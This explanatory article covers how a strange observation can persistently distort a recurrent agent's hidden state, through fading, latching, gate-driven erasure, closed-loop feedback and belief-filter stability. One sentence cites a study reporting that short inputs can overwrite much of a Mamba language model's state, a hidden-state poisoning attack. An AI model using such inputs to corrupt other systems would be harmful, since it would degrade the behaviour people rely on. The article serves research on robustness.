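# How an unfamiliar observation can damage a recurrent agent's later behaviour

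## What does a recurrent agent carry from one step to the next?

A recurrent agent is a program that chooses a sequence of actions and carries a fixed-size summary of its past observations from each step to the next. This summary, called the *hidden state*, is a list of numbers that changes with every new observation. Engineers give robots and game-playing programs this kind of memory because a single camera image often leaves out information the agent needs to choose an action. The memory also lets an observation influence later decisions, whether or not it was useful. An *out-of-distribution observation*, meaning an observation, or a sequence of them, that training rarely or never produced, can therefore alter the agent's behaviour well after it arrives.

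### Acting on what is no longer in view

Most work on such agents comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step t the agent receives an *observation* oₜ, such as an image or a set of joint angles. A rule, the *policy*, turns what the agent has received into an action aₜ. The environment responds with a reward rₜ and a new observation. One run from a starting situation to an end is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

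G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.98, a reward of 4 that arrives after fifty steps adds about 1.46 to the return. The *action value*, or Q value, of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent with good estimates of these values can choose the action with the highest estimate.

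The simplest policy uses the current observation and nothing else:

aₜ = π(oₜ)

This is enough when the observation contains everything relevant. When it does not, the task is *partially observable*. *RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, includes a clear example called Put Back Block. The robot moves a block from its pad to the centre of the table, presses a button, and must then return the block to the same pad. By then the candidate pads are empty and look alike, so the robot needs information from one earlier image to identify the right pad.

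Chen and colleagues trained each policy on 50 demonstrations and tested it in 100 trials. The five policies without explicit memory completed the task in 0 to 18% of trials, compared with 90% for their own design, Mem-0. Mem-0 had also learned from extra labels, which may account for part of the difference. In a cleaner test, they removed the single slot in which Mem-0 stores the first image, and its success rate fell to 35%.

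A common compromise is to act on the last k observations:

aₜ = π(oₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, oₜ)

Most robot policies act on a window of the last k observations, according to Chen and colleagues. An observation drops out of the window after k steps, which hurts the robot if the image showed the right pad but helps if the image was corrupt. Policies of this kind, and those that use only the current observation, are *feed-forward agents*.

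A recurrent agent replaces the window with the hidden state h:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ),  aₜ = π(hₜ, oₜ)

Here f is a neural network and h₀ is a starting value, usually all zeros. Writing out three steps shows where the observations go:

h₁ = f(h₀, o₁)

h₂ = f(f(h₀, o₁), o₂)

h₃ = f(f(f(h₀, o₁), o₂), o₃)

The first observation is still inside the formula at step 3, and it will be there at step 3,000. No step exists at which it must drop out. How much it still matters is a separate question, and the answer depends on f: a network that multiplied the old state by zero would lose the past at once. (Many agents also feed the previous action into f. The letter x below stands for the whole input, with or without it.)

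A recurrent agent's stored history can change its actions even when its current input stays the same. *M²-WAM* (2026) describes a robot policy with several kinds of memory and tests it on the Put Back Block task. The test held the current input and the simulated scene fixed at step 304 and supplied a stored history either from just before that step or from before step 272. The robot's movements over the next 16 actions differed between the two histories.

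*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) reports a harsher intervention, in which a robot policy's stored history was replaced partway through a run with history from a run that had the opposite target. The test was *closed-loop*, meaning that the robot kept acting and its altered actions changed what it observed next; an open-loop test replays recorded observations. For each policy, all 48 runs went for the other run's target and none succeeded. Restoring a run's own memory reproduced its saved actions exactly, so the act of swapping did not itself cause the failures. These policies store a bank of past items rather than one blended state, but the dependence on what is stored is the same.

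### How the update rules work

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, compared seven memory designs in game-playing agents. Among them was the *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), which mixes the old state with a newly computed candidate h̃ₜ, entry by entry:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network computes the gate zₜ, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, from the old state and the new input. If an entry is 0.8 and its candidate is −1, a gate of 0.1 moves the entry only to 0.62, while a gate of 1 replaces it with −1. The older *long short-term memory* network (LSTM) works on the same principle, but carries an additional vector and has separate gates for keeping old content and admitting new content.

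A *linear recurrence* drops the gates:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

Training sets the matrices A and B, which then stay the same for every input. If the state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = 1, three steps give h₃ = 0.729h₀ + 0.81x₁ + 0.9x₂ + x₃. Designers like this form because it is considerably faster to train than a GRU. A GRU has to finish one step before starting the next, but a computer can group the terms of a linear recurrence and work on the groups in parallel.

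A *selective state space model* such as Mamba keeps most of that speed and brings back a choice about what to retain:

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ) xₜ

The matrices now depend on the current input, so an input can leave the state almost unchanged or largely replace it. A GRU's gate also depends on the old state, so a distorted state can change what the network keeps next. Within a single Mamba layer, what is kept depends only on that layer's input.

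The state can be a matrix rather than a vector. *DRAM* (Zhao, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a memory module for robot policies, uses a matrix that associates features of past images with one another, and corrects it at each frame. Zhao, Shan and colleagues point out that LSTMs and linear attention both compute the new state from the old state and the new input. A fixed-size state takes the same amount of storage however many steps the agent has taken.

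A standard *transformer* instead stores a separate entry for each past step in a key-value cache. At every new step it compares the current input with all the entries and takes a weighted average of their contents. The cache grows as the episode goes on unless the designer caps it, in which case the transformer has a window like the one above. *RoboRAM* (Wang, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a robot memory that can move back and forth along its own record, uses the separate entries to restore an earlier memory exactly, by cutting off the later ones. A GRU can't do this because it mixes each observation into a fixed-size memory, which leaves no separate entry to delete and no earlier state to return to.

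### What the hidden state comes to hold

Returning the block does not require the old image itself. A good estimate of which pad it showed will do. The general form of such an estimate is the *belief*: the probability of each possible true situation, given everything observed and done so far. Bayes' rule updates it one step at a time:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T is the probability that action a turns situation s into s′, and O is the probability of observing o′ in situation s′. The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose there are two pads and a blurred camera that picks out the correct one 80% of the time. A first reading of "left" raises the agent's belief that the left pad is correct from 50% to 80%, and a second, independent reading of "left" raises it to 94%. Once the block is in the centre, the camera shows the same picture whichever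 pad is correct, so the observation is uninformative and the belief stays at 94%.

Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same Q values, so the belief keeps everything the agent needs from the history to choose actions. The belief can also be updated recurrently, because the old belief and the new input determine the new one. But computing it requires the transition function T and the observation function O, which a learning agent usually does not have.

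Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether networks learn something like a belief without being given one as a training target. They trained five types of recurrent network, including GRUs and LSTMs, to predict Q values. In one task, the T-Maze, the first observation indicates whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the squares in between all look the same. The correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one gives −0.1. For an agent that has lost the first observation, either turn has an expected reward of 1.95.

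Throughout training, Lambrechts and colleagues compared the hidden states with beliefs that they computed separately. They measured the *mutual information* between the two, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A corridor of length 50 allows 102 situations, so the maximum is 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. Mutual information rose during training along with the return. The correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the four other tasks. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return in this maze.

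Of the 6.67 bits, 5.67 concern the agent's position in the corridor and only one concerns the location of the treasure, so a high score does not guarantee that the state encodes where the treasure is. Mutual information also measures only what the state contains, so it cannot prove that the policy uses that information. Still, a result that appears across five tasks is hard to attribute to chance. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, a neuroscience study of a recurrent network that learned to estimate future reward from incomplete information.

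Training tends to favour useful information in the hidden state, but the state can still hold a good deal that should not affect the agent's next action. Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. Information about them generally fell during training, while information about the relevant variables rose. But with four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, a GRU's hidden state still carried more information about them than about the maze, partly because there was so much more of it to carry.

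Lambrechts and colleagues ran their most relevant check for strange observations on GRUs alone. They made the agent take random actions with increasing frequency, up to a fully random policy, which produced histories unlike those of the learned policy. The hidden states still carried information about the belief, but less as the randomness increased. The researchers considered this reasonable generalisation, and for their test it was. However, random actions only rearrange familiar observations, and training had included some random actions. The check therefore doesn't show how the hidden states would change after an image of a kind the network has never received.

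Designers can also build the belief into the agent. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the usual hidden state with an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. In the simplest version, linear recurrences produce both.

### When the state starts afresh

Agents normally *reset* their hidden state to its starting value at the beginning of each episode. Nothing clears it during the episode unless the designer has added a rule to clear it. One alternative to a reset is a *refresh*, which replaces the hidden state with one rebuilt from selected observations or restored from a saved copy.

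Some agents keep their hidden state across episodes on purpose. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained agents of this kind on mazes and simple video games, using plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba. The agent plays several episodes of the same task in a row. After each episode in a maze, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so information about the maze from the first attempt can guide later ones. The agent improves without any change to its weights. However, a distorted hidden state also carries over into the next episode.

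Training sets the weights, which define f and π. While the agent runs, f computes the hidden state. If one of two copies of a trained agent receives a corrupted image, their weights remain identical, and a reset makes the copies interchangeable again. Damage to the weights, for example from training on corrupted data, survives every reset. *State contamination* is a lasting change in the hidden state that a reset can remove, caused by a past observation that should no longer matter, which alters later decisions. The term comes from a comparison of seven memory designs by Wang and colleagues, who measured the effect in trained agents. "Permanent" contamination therefore means contamination that lasts until something clears the state.

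The line blurs in an agent that is still learning, since a distorted episode can enter its training data and from there shift the weights. It also blurs in *test-time training*, one of the seven designs, where the hidden state is itself a small set of weights W that takes a learning step on every input:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇L(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

L is an error that the network computes from the input alone, and η sets the step size. Despite the name, these weights behave as a hidden state. They change during the episode while the rest of the network stays fixed, and a reset restores them.

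## How can one strange input outlast the moment in which it was seen?

The hidden state 3,000 steps into an episode is still a function of the first observation, but that observation may no longer affect the state's value. One way to check whether an input still has an effect is to run two copies of a network on the same inputs, except that one copy receives a corrupted image at a single step. Any later difference between their hidden states comes from that image.

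### How a difference travels

Let δ₀ be the difference between the two hidden states just after the corrupted image. The next update changes both states. If δ₀ is small, the new difference is close to

δ₁ ≈ J₁ δ₀

where J₁ is a *Jacobian*, a matrix of local sensitivities. The number in row i and column j is the amount by which entry i of the new state changes per unit of change in entry j of the old one. Each later update multiplies the difference by a Jacobian of its own, so after k steps

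δₖ ≈ Jₖ Jₖ₋₁ … J₂ J₁ δ₀

*On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) treats Jacobians as maps that carry a disturbance forward along the path of the state. The corrupted image sets the initial disturbance, δ₀. The Jacobians depend on the weights, the current state and the ordinary inputs that follow, so the same disturbance can fade in one part of an episode and persist in another.

If the state is a single number, each Jacobian is a number too. A value of 0.9 at every step leaves 35% of the difference after ten steps, a value of 1 leaves all of it, and a value of 1.1 makes it 2.6 times as large. In a network whose state has hundreds of entries, a disturbance to one combination of entries may vanish while a disturbance to another persists or grows. Old differences always fade in a network with the property of *contraction*, which means that its updates bring any two hidden states closer together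 when given the same inputs.

The *Lyapunov exponent* summarises the product of Jacobians as an average growth rate per step:

Λ = lim (1/k) ln(|δₖ| / |δ₀|)

In the limit, δ₀ approaches zero and the run becomes very long. A negative Λ means small differences shrink on average, a positive Λ means they grow, and a value near zero means they roughly keep their size. If each step multiplies the difference by 0.9, Λ is about −0.105. A network has one exponent for each entry of its state, and the largest usually determines whether a disturbance grows or shrinks, because almost any disturbance has some component in the corresponding direction. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports values that peak just below zero for a trained navigation GRU.

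A disturbance can grow for a while even when the exponent is negative. For example, suppose a state has two entries that each keep 90% of their value per step, and the second also adds five times its value to the first at each step. A disturbance of 1 in the second entry grows to about 19 in the first after nine steps, and doesn't fall back below 1 there until step 55. When Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden states of agents playing two video games, they saw long excursions before the states settled.

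In a *chaotic* network, tiny differences between two copies keep growing until their states are unrelated. In *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, Laurent and von Brecht (2016) found chaos in an LSTM with only two units and no input. Two states that started within 10⁻⁷ of each other were far apart after about 50 steps. When the researchers started 100,000 copies within that distance of a single point, the copies had spread over nearly the whole region the network ever visits after 200 steps.

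The same researchers tested an LSTM with 228 units that they had trained to predict words in a standard text collection. With all inputs set to zero, states that started close together again drifted apart. With real text as input, even states that started far apart came together after about 70 steps. The weights were the same in both runs, so whether the network forgot its starting state depended on the inputs. *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (2020) reports a different result without input: its text-generating networks almost always settled to one fixed state. Chaos is possible in these networks but far from universal, and a steady flow of informative inputs can suppress it.

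### Fading

The simplest case is a linear recurrence with a single number as its state. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from a trained agent:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Suppose that one input is 50 units too large. The excess in the state is 50 at that step and 50λᵏ after k more steps. The table shows how long the excess takes to fall below 1, and how much of a useful cue of size 1 would remain after a 50-step corridor.

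| Retention factor λ | Steps until the excess is below 1 | Share of a cue left after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 38 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 390 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 3,911 | 95% |
| 1 | never | 100% |

A network with λ = 0.9 soon loses the glitch, but it also loses the cue by the end of the corridor. At 0.999, it still has the cue and most of the glitch. The factor λ multiplies everything in the state equally, so this network cannot keep the cue while discarding the glitch.

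How long a disturbance lasts depends much more on retention than on the size of the error. When λ is 0.9, a glitch of 500 units takes only 21 more steps to fade than a glitch of 50. Whether the damage counts as permanent depends on the length of the episode. A disturbance of 390 steps would outlast a 200-step episode but take up only a small part of a 10,000-step one.

Gated networks have their own version of λ. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) explains that in an LSTM, the sensitivity of the memory vector to its own previous value is the forget gate, which controls how much old content is kept. If that gate stays at 0.99, a disturbance on this direct path follows the second row of the table. The full Jacobian has further terms, because the disturbed state also feeds into the gates at the next step.

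Training a network to use early cues favours slow directions in its state. The training algorithm has to trace an error at the end of an episode back to the cue, and this calculation uses the same product of Jacobians. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) shows that the training signal shrinks exponentially when the exponents are negative, explodes when they are positive, and does neither when they are near zero. An agent that has learned to use an observation from hundreds of steps ago is therefore likely to have some directions in which differences barely shrink. If a strange image pushes the state along one of them, the effect will last about as long as the cue's would have.

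A repeated fault does more harm. If a dirty lens adds one unit at every step, the excess climbs towards 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999. Luo, Tu and colleagues derived the same kind of sum in *Efficient Recurrent Off-Policy RL Requires a Context-Encoder-Specific Learning Rate* (2024) to bound how far a small change in the weights can alter a network's outputs over an episode. Their proof assumes that every update shrinks differences by at least some fixed factor. They justify this for GRUs and LSTMs by noting that sigmoid functions keep each gate between 0 and 1, but this does not account for a GRU's ability to rebuild its old state while computing the new one.

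### Switching

A second illustration uses a unit that feeds its own value back strongly:

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With no input, this unit settles near +0.96 or −0.96. It can also stay at 0, but the slightest push moves it toward one of those two values.

If the state starts at its lower resting value and receives a single input of 3, it becomes tanh(−1.92 + 3), or about +0.80. If the inputs then return to zero, the state rises to 0.92, then 0.95, and settles at +0.96. No number of later inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 can bring it back. Even if every input is −0.5, the state stays near +0.80. A steady input must be slightly below −0.53 before the upper resting value disappears and the state falls to the lower side.

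Whether the unit recovers depends sharply on the size of the strange input. From the lower resting value, a single input of 1.8 takes the state to about −0.11, and with zero inputs afterwards it returns to −0.96. An input of 2.0 takes the state to about +0.09, and it then climbs to +0.96 and stays there. An experimenter who tested only inputs up to 1.8 would wrongly conclude that the unit always recovers.

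The Lyapunov exponent would support the same mistaken conclusion. The Jacobian of this unit is 2(1 − hₜ²), which is about 0.17 at either resting value, so a small disturbance there shrinks by more than four fifths at every step. This makes the unit look far more stable than the linear one with λ = 0.9. But the exponent describes only tiny disturbances. An input of 3 pushes the state across the boundary at 0, and the state then settles at the wrong resting value, which is just as stable as the original one.

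Remembering a cue depends on this mechanism. Suppose an input of +3 means "the treasure is up", −3 means "the treasure is down", and the corridor produces only inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The unit then holds the answer throughout the corridor, without the loss that occurs in the linear network. El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, restate an earlier general result that a network can store information reliably only if its state stays near a stable resting point, where the Jacobian is below 1. A network that resists noise in this way also resists any correction weaker than the original cue.

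*The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of 500 units that learned to hold a setting after the input that set it had ended. The network received two varying signals and had to copy one of them to its output. Brief pulses on two other inputs indicated which signal to copy. Each kind of pulse arrived about once in 100 steps, so the network had to hold the current setting in between. When the researchers switched the pulses off and started the trained network from 100 different states, every run settled into one of two trajectories, one for each setting. An unfamiliar input that acted on the units like the pulse for the other signal would leave this network copying the wrong signal until the next real pulse.

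Ceni and colleagues also studied when a network can have two such courses. Their small example is tanh(1.01x + wu), where x is the state, u is a random input between −1 and 1, and w sets the input's strength. Without input, the network has resting points near +0.17 and −0.17. At w = 0.0006 there are two courses, and the starting state determines which one the network follows. At w = 0.01 all starting states lead to a single course, which switches between the areas around the two old resting points. At w = 0.05 there is also a single course, which wanders around zero. Strong everyday inputs therefore erase both old disturbances and stored cues.

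GRUs can have latches too. In *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021) analysed very small GRUs with no input. They found that a single unit can have two stable resting states with an unstable one between them, and they describe it as a switch that inputs can push back and forth. Two independent units of this kind have four stable states, and a two-unit GRU with suitable weights can have five. So GRUs do not always contract. If two copies of a network rest in different stable states and get the same inputs, the distance between them need not shrink.

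Jordan and colleagues analysed what a GRU can do, but they did not measure how often training produces latches in an agent. They chose weights that display each case and treated time as continuous, which rules out some of the more erratic behaviour of real networks. Their attempts to train GRUs to hold a continuous range of values, such as a direction on a circle, failed. The best approximation to a line of resting points was a region where the state drifts very slowly. A GRU that must remember an angle may therefore store it in slow directions, where a disturbance fades gradually, while a latch suits a choice between two pads.

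A gate can protect a latch against a brief disturbance. If the unit from the illustration is placed inside a GRU with its update gate fixed at 0.1, each step moves the state only a tenth of the way to the new candidate. A single input of 3 now moves the state from −0.96 to −0.78, and the state then returns to −0.96. The same input has to last seven steps before the state crosses zero and stays on the other side. This GRU would recover from one corrupted frame, but a hand in front of the camera for half a second could still flip its state. These figures depend on the gate staying at 0.1 when the strange input arrives.

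### Erasure

Gates respond to the input, and this opens a route by which a strange observation does damage without leaving anything of itself behind. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the selective state space model, shows that in its simplest form the update is

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where the network computes the gate gₜ from the current input. A gate near 1 wipes the old content and starts again from the current input. The paper presents this as an advantage, since a network can discard irrelevant history or clear its state where one episode ends and the next begins.

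Suppose the state stores a cue as the value 1, and every step of the corridor produces a gate of 0.01 and an input of 0. After 50 steps the state is still 0.61. If a strange image then produces a gate of 0.99, the state drops to 0.006. The cue is lost even if the image writes nothing in its place. The network works normally afterwards, but it cannot recover the cue, which appeared only at the start of the corridor.

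An undisturbed copy still holds about 0.60, so the difference between the two is about 0.6, and at a gate of 0.01 that difference shrinks by 1% per step. The damage therefore lasts as long as the cue would have lasted. In a task where the agent sees the relevant fact again, the next sighting repairs the damage. The latch can lose its memory in the same way. An input of 3 sends both resting states to the upper side, so the two hidden states converge, as contraction requires. This erases the memory, because only the difference between those states recorded which cue the unit had stored.

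Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, measured how much depends on a few gate values in two Mamba language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models read a name, then a long list of names and phone numbers, and had to return that name's number. Accuracy fell as the list grew, even though the name came first and a model could in principle store one number and ignore the rest. Adding one word to mark the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists.

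The researchers then copied the gate values for the ten or so tokens of the target number from a run with the marker into a run without it, which raised accuracy nearly to the level of the marked run. Copying the values in the other direction lowered accuracy to the level of the unmarked run. Scaling up the gates at those tokens made accuracy almost perfect, and scaling them down reduced it to nearly zero.

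Yarden and colleagues trace the errors to timing within the network. Without the marker, a token's internal representation did not clearly show whether the token mattered until nearly ten layers in, and the gates reflected this only several layers later. By then, earlier layers had already made many of the updates that determine what the state keeps. The models were reading ordinary text, not unfamiliar input, and were not acting in an environment. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that a learned gate will stay shut whenever an input should be ignored. Training shapes how the gate responds to the training inputs, but nothing in the design fixes its value on a new kind of image. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that some short inputs overwrite much of such a model's state.

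### When the surroundings carry the disturbance

All of these cases assume that both copies receive the same later inputs, but in closed loop those inputs soon differ. A robot that misreads one image may push a block off the table, and from then on the camera shows a scene that none of the robot's demonstrations contained. The robot's next action is also likely to be poor, which makes the following scene even less familiar. Resetting the hidden state does not solve this problem, because the block is still off the table.

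The disturbance formula covers this case if δ describes the agent and its surroundings together. Write s for the physical situation and h for the hidden state. The combined Jacobian then has four blocks:

J = [ ∂s′/∂s  ∂s′/∂h ; ∂h′/∂s  ∂h′/∂h ]

Here s′ and h′ are the values one step later. The top right block is the effect of the hidden state on the world through the agent's actions, and the bottom left block is the effect of the world on the hidden state through observations. Suppose s and h are single numbers, and at each step each keeps half of its own disturbance and passes 0.6 of it to the other. Either one would recover within a few steps on its own, but when they are coupled, a disturbance shared equally between them grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per step. An open-loop test on recorded observations would show the network recovering normally, because recorded observations don't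 respond to the agent's actions.

A feed-forward agent has no h, but the top left block remains, and it includes the agent's own reactions to the situation. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied how sensitive this loop between agent and situation is in seven simulated control tasks. They trained two feed-forward agents, SAC and TD3, and one agent with a recurrent model of its environment, Dreamer V3. They changed the starting situation by 10⁻⁴ units and compared the runs with and without the change over 1,000 steps. The simulations had no randomness, so any difference between the runs had to come from that change.

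In the simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the disturbed runs of SAC and TD3 converged with the undisturbed ones. In the four tasks with a walking or running body, all three kinds of agent had positive Lyapunov exponents. When the torso angle of one walking SAC agent, which keeps no memory, was changed by 0.0005 degrees, its path visibly diverged after about 50 steps. Agents that took no actions had an exponent of zero, so the instability came from the trained policies and their interaction with the body. *GIFT* (2026) shows the same sensitivity in a SAC agent that controls a simulated humanoid.

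This kind of separation does not always harm performance. A walker whose left foot lands where its right foot would have been is on a different course but may be walking equally well. Young and Pugeault therefore also measured rewards, and found that in the four harder tasks they too were highly sensitive to the starting situation. Some tiny changes greatly reduced the total reward of a walking agent that performed well on average. The researchers changed the physical situation rather than the agent's observation of it, but a single wrong observation has a similar effect one step later, when the wrong action has moved the body.

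Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even in the simple tasks where the two feed-forward agents were stable. Its recurrent state may not be the cause, because it also differs from them in how it learns and chooses actions. The experiment does show that a lasting effect from one disturbance does not prove that the hidden state was contaminated. To test whether the hidden state carries the effect, a researcher has to clear or replace it without changing the surroundings, or replay the same observations to the disturbed and undisturbed copies of the agent.

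### What bounds and gates can prevent

The tanh function limits the damage. A faulty reading of 50 moves the linear unit by 50, but no input can move a tanh unit by more than 2. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, 2020) proves that a GRU state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there for any input, and that a state that starts outside this range enters it in finite time. The memory vector of an LSTM has a looser limit. Each step can add up to 1 to an entry, so with a forget gate of 0.99, a long run of extreme inputs can push that entry towards 100.

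Bounding the size of a network's state does not limit how long an input's effect can last. Both resting states of the latch lie within the permitted range, and so does every state of a chaotic LSTM's output vector. Keeping a GRU's gates strictly below 1 does not guarantee that the effect fades either, because the candidate it mixes in also depends on the old state and can restore what the gate removes. Laurent and von Brecht removed this restoring path by building a gated network whose new content comes only from the current input. They proved that its state always decays to zero once the inputs stop.

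Bonassi and colleagues give a condition on the weights of an ordinary GRU that guarantees forgetting. A GRU has a second gate that scales the old state where it enters the candidate. In the simplest case, where the gates are constant, the recurrent weight multiplied by an upper bound on this second gate must be less than 1. The latch in the illustration has a recurrent weight of 2, so it does not meet this condition when the second gate is fully open. The condition is stricter when the gates vary with the state, because a disturbance can then also act by changing the gates.

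A GRU that fails the test may still forget old differences, because the condition has to hold for every possible state and input, including combinations that never occur. Bonassi and colleagues warn that the condition can be very conservative. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) makes the same criticism and attributes the conservatism to worst-case bounds on the weights. A GRU that passes will forget old differences as long as both copies keep receiving the same inputs. In closed loop, the inputs stop matching as soon as the disturbed copy takes a different action.

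## Would a perfect memory recover from a strange observation?

An agent may keep acting badly after a corrupted image because training gave it a poor update rule, or because any agent with a memory would have done the same. Comparing it with an agent that has a perfect memory, meaning one that computes the belief exactly at every step, helps to separate these explanations. If the exact belief recovers from an observation but the trained hidden state does not, the learned update rule is at fault. If the exact belief also stays wrong, the damage comes from relying on memory, and training cannot remove it.

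### Outvoting a bad reading

Bayes' rule has a prediction step, which uses the transition function T to account for changes in the situation, and a correction step, which uses the observation function O to favour situations that make the new observation likely.

Suppose the agent in the two-pad example has a camera that identifies the correct pad 80% of the time. The pads never change, so the prediction step has no effect and each update only multiplies the odds. A reading of "left" multiplies the odds in favour of the left pad by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a reading of "right" divides them by 4. The table shows the belief in "left" after each step when the left pad is correct and the third reading is misleading. In the first case, that reading is an ordinary misreading. In the second, it is a strange image that counts as 99-to-1 evidence for the right pad under the agent's model.

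| Step | Reading | Belief with an ordinary misreading | Belief with a strange image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | left | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | misleading | 80% | 14% |
| 4 | left | 94% | 39% |
| 5 | left | 98% | 72% |
| 6 | left | 99.6% | 91% |
| 7 | left | 99.9% | 98% |

The ordinary misreading cancels one correct reading. The strange image does more harm, and it takes four correct readings to raise the belief above its earlier level. The number of correct readings needed rises slowly with the strength of the false evidence. About ten can cancel an image that counts as false evidence at odds of a million to one.

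This agent never forgets the strange image. A copy that received a third "left" instead would have odds 396 times as high, and further readings would not change that ratio. The image stops mattering only because both become nearly certain. After step 7, the agent is at 98% and the copy is at 99.99%.

A perfect memory can truly forget a reading only if the situation can change. Suppose that instead of the pads there is a door with a 10% chance of opening or closing at every step, and that it happens to stay open. Even if a strange reading lowers the belief in "open" to zero, the prediction step raises it to 10% before the next reading. Four readings of "open" in a row then raise it to 31%, 68%, 88% and 94%.

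### When different starting beliefs converge

This recovery is a case of a more general property called *filter stability*. A filter is stable if two agents that start with different beliefs, but then take the same actions and receive the same observations, end up with nearly the same belief. This applies to a strange observation if the distorted belief it leaves can be treated as a bad starting belief, and if ordinary observations follow.

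One route to filter stability is *mixing*, in which the situation changes unpredictably enough for the past to lose its relevance. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, use a theorem that measures mixing with the *Dobrushin coefficient* δ. For any two situations, this coefficient adds up the probability that their distributions over outcomes have in common, and it takes the smallest total over all pairs. An open door stays open with probability 0.9 and a closed one opens with probability 0.1, so they share 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The camera's readings for the two cases share 0.4. After n steps, the expected distance between the two beliefs is at most

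2αⁿ, with α = (1 − δ(T))(2 − δ(O))

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and δ(T) is the value for the least favourable action. The beliefs converge exponentially if α is below 1 and the wrong starting belief gives some probability to every state that has nonzero probability under the right one. A door that changes 30% of the time has α = 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64, so the expected distance falls to 0.023 within ten steps.

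For the door that changes 10% of the time, α is 1.28, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the belief recovered within four readings. The condition α < 1 is sufficient but not necessary, and convergence is reported by Kara and Yüksel in a case that fails it. For a fact that never changes, δ(T) is 0 and α can't fall below 1, so the theorem never applies to the two pads. A better camera also makes α larger, which seems backwards.

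Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, object to conditions of this kind and take the other route, through informative observations. They require that any two beliefs b and b′ predict noticeably different observations:

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ ω‖b − b′‖₁ for some ω > 0

Here Oᵀb is the distribution of observations that belief b predicts, and ‖·‖₁ sums absolute differences. The 80% camera has ω = 0.6. The condition doesn't restrict how the situation changes, so it covers the pads as long as the camera keeps showing something about them. Golowich and colleagues prove that an agent that starts by treating all S situations as equally likely will, on average, come within ε of the correct belief after a number of steps proportional to log(S/ε)/ω⁴. A follow-up, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), states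 the result for a wide range of starting beliefs.

The theorem establishes that recovery is exponential, but it can't be used to predict how long recovery takes because the constants in the proof are enormous. The central lemma guarantees only that a related measure of distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ω⁴/2⁴⁰ per reading. Under that guarantee, halving the measure could take about six trillion readings for the 80% camera.

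Both results imply that a short history can be enough. If the influence of the starting belief fades, an agent can start from any reasonable belief, update it with the last N observations and actions, and arrive at nearly the correct current belief. Kara and Yüksel prove that the best policy using such a window loses at most K αᴺ γᴺ compared with the best policy that uses the whole history, where K is a constant and γ is the discount factor. Their constants require γ to be below 0.2, but the T-Maze agents had γ = 0.98. Another of their theorems allows larger values of γ, but its bound depends on the worst possible sequence of observations instead of the average one. Golowich and colleagues need only a window whose length grows with the logarithm of the episode length. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a similar geometric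 decline in error for agents that must also satisfy constraints.

In such tasks, once the strange image has left its window, a window agent can do almost as well as an agent with a perfect memory. A recurrent agent that is still acting on the image long afterwards has learned a poor way to update its memory.

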